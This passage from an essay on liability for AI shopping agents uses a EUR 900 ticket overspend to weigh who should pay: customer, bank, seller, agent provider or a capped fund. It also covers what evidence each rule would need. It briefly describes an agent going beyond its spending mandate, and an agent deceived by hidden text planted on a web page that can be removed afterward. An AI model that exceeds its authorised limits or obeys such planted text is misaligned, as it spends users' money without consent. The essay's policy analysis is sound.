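| The agent's company answers for its product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| A scheme fund with caps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 350 |

If Ingrid decides to go to the concert after all, she gets some benefit from the purchase. It would be fair for her to pay the EUR 300 she had planned to spend, and for the others to divide the remaining EUR 600.

The case for making the customer pay is that she chose the agent and wrote the mandate. That rule is reasonable when the agent stays within its limits and buys something she dislikes, because otherwise anyone could return a purchase by blaming the software. It is a poor rule for the EUR 900 loss, since she had already done the one thing that should have prevented it.

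Banks can spread losses over many customers and have the systems to refuse a payment. If Ingrid's bank had held her mandate, it could have stopped this payment by simply comparing 900 with 300. But a bank that never saw the mandate could not make that check. Making it pay regardless would encourage it to block outside agents, as the US banks are already doing. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities and better management of agents could solve many of these problems, which would make it fairer to hold banks to the limits they receive.

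The ticket site earns money from the sale and knows exactly what it sold. If it received the mandate and ignored it, it should refund the money. But relying on sellers would require small shops to get new software to read mandates, and some would stop accepting agents instead. A fraudulent seller would not refund anyone.

Only the company that provides an agent can repair it. At the conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The cost may be modest. If one purchase in 10,000 went over its limit by EUR 600, a company that repaid every excess would need to set aside six cents per purchase. But identical agents tend to fail together. If 3,000 of them each overspent by EUR 600 in one afternoon, the company would owe EUR 1.8 million, and a small company might go bankrupt before it repaid Ingrid.

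A fund could cover that risk. Suppose the customer pays the first a euros of a loss L, the agent's company pays up to b, and the fund pays what is left up to f:

customer = min(L, a)

company = min(L − customer, b)

fund = min(L − customer − company, f)

The last row of the table shows how Ingrid's EUR 900 is divided when a = 50, b = 500 and f = 5,000. The scheme's members would finance the fund, and companies whose agents caused more losses could pay higher fees. Bearing EUR 50 herself gives Ingrid a small reason to choose her agent carefully and not to invent claims.

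In October 2024, Britain's payments regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most victims whom fraudsters trick into making transfers, up to GBP 85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. An opinion piece in Digital Transactions (2026) compares agent losses with the dispute over those transfers and over Zelle, a US payment service, and argues that the rules should change before losses grow. The British split is attractive because it gives the receiving bank a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. An agent scheme could give ticket sites and AI companies a similar reason to improve if it made them share the cost when each could have stopped the purchase.

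The most sensible rule for the EUR 900 seems to be that whoever received the limit and still let the payment through should pay. If the agent's company did not pass the limit on, it should pay. If the site and the bank both had the mandate, they could split the cost. Ingrid should get her money back before they settle who pays, as European bank customers do after an unauthorised payment. The same rule covers an agent that was deceived, as long as the deception took it over its limit.

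Who pays for an honest error should depend on the wording Ingrid signed. If the summary on her screen read "up to EUR 300 per ticket", she should pay. If it read only "up to EUR 300", the company should cover the difference, because it wrote an ambiguous summary and then interpreted it in the more expensive way.

### The evidence each rule would need

| Who would pay | What somebody has to prove | Who has the evidence |
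|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent stayed within its mandate, or she had not yet told the bank to stop accepting it | Her bank and the agent's company |
| Bank | The payment lacked consent, or the bank had the mandate and ignored it | The bank |
| Ticket site | The mandate arrived with the order | The site, and the agent's company if it logged the order |
| Agent's company | The agent went beyond its instructions or misread them | The company |
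| Fund | Which of the four failures occurred, so that the fund can recover its money | All of them, in part |

Ingrid appears in the last column only if the others send her copies. She has a notification from her bank and perhaps a copy of the mandate, yet the US terms would require her to produce documents. If the bank gave her a dated receipt when she dismissed the agent, both sides would have the proof that Wells Fargo wants. A receipt would also be easier to demand than a record from an AI company, which may have no standard way to confirm that an agent has stopped.

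A mandate with separate fields for the total, the number of tickets and the price per ticket would rule out one explanation before a dispute began. Proving that a key was stolen is harder, because the company would have to show where its agent was running when the payment went through. The company also has an incentive to blame theft if theft means that the bank pays first. An independent body, such as the one that runs the fund, should therefore be able to demand the logs.

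Evidence that an agent was deceived is the easiest to lose. The hidden text may have been on the web page for only an hour, and the person who planted it can remove it as soon as the money arrives. Unless the agent's company saved the page as the agent received it, Ingrid's case would look like an exceeded mandate or a simple misreading. Saving every page an agent visits would be expensive and would record a lot about its owner, but saving only the pages from the last few minutes before each payment would probably catch most of the deceptive ones.
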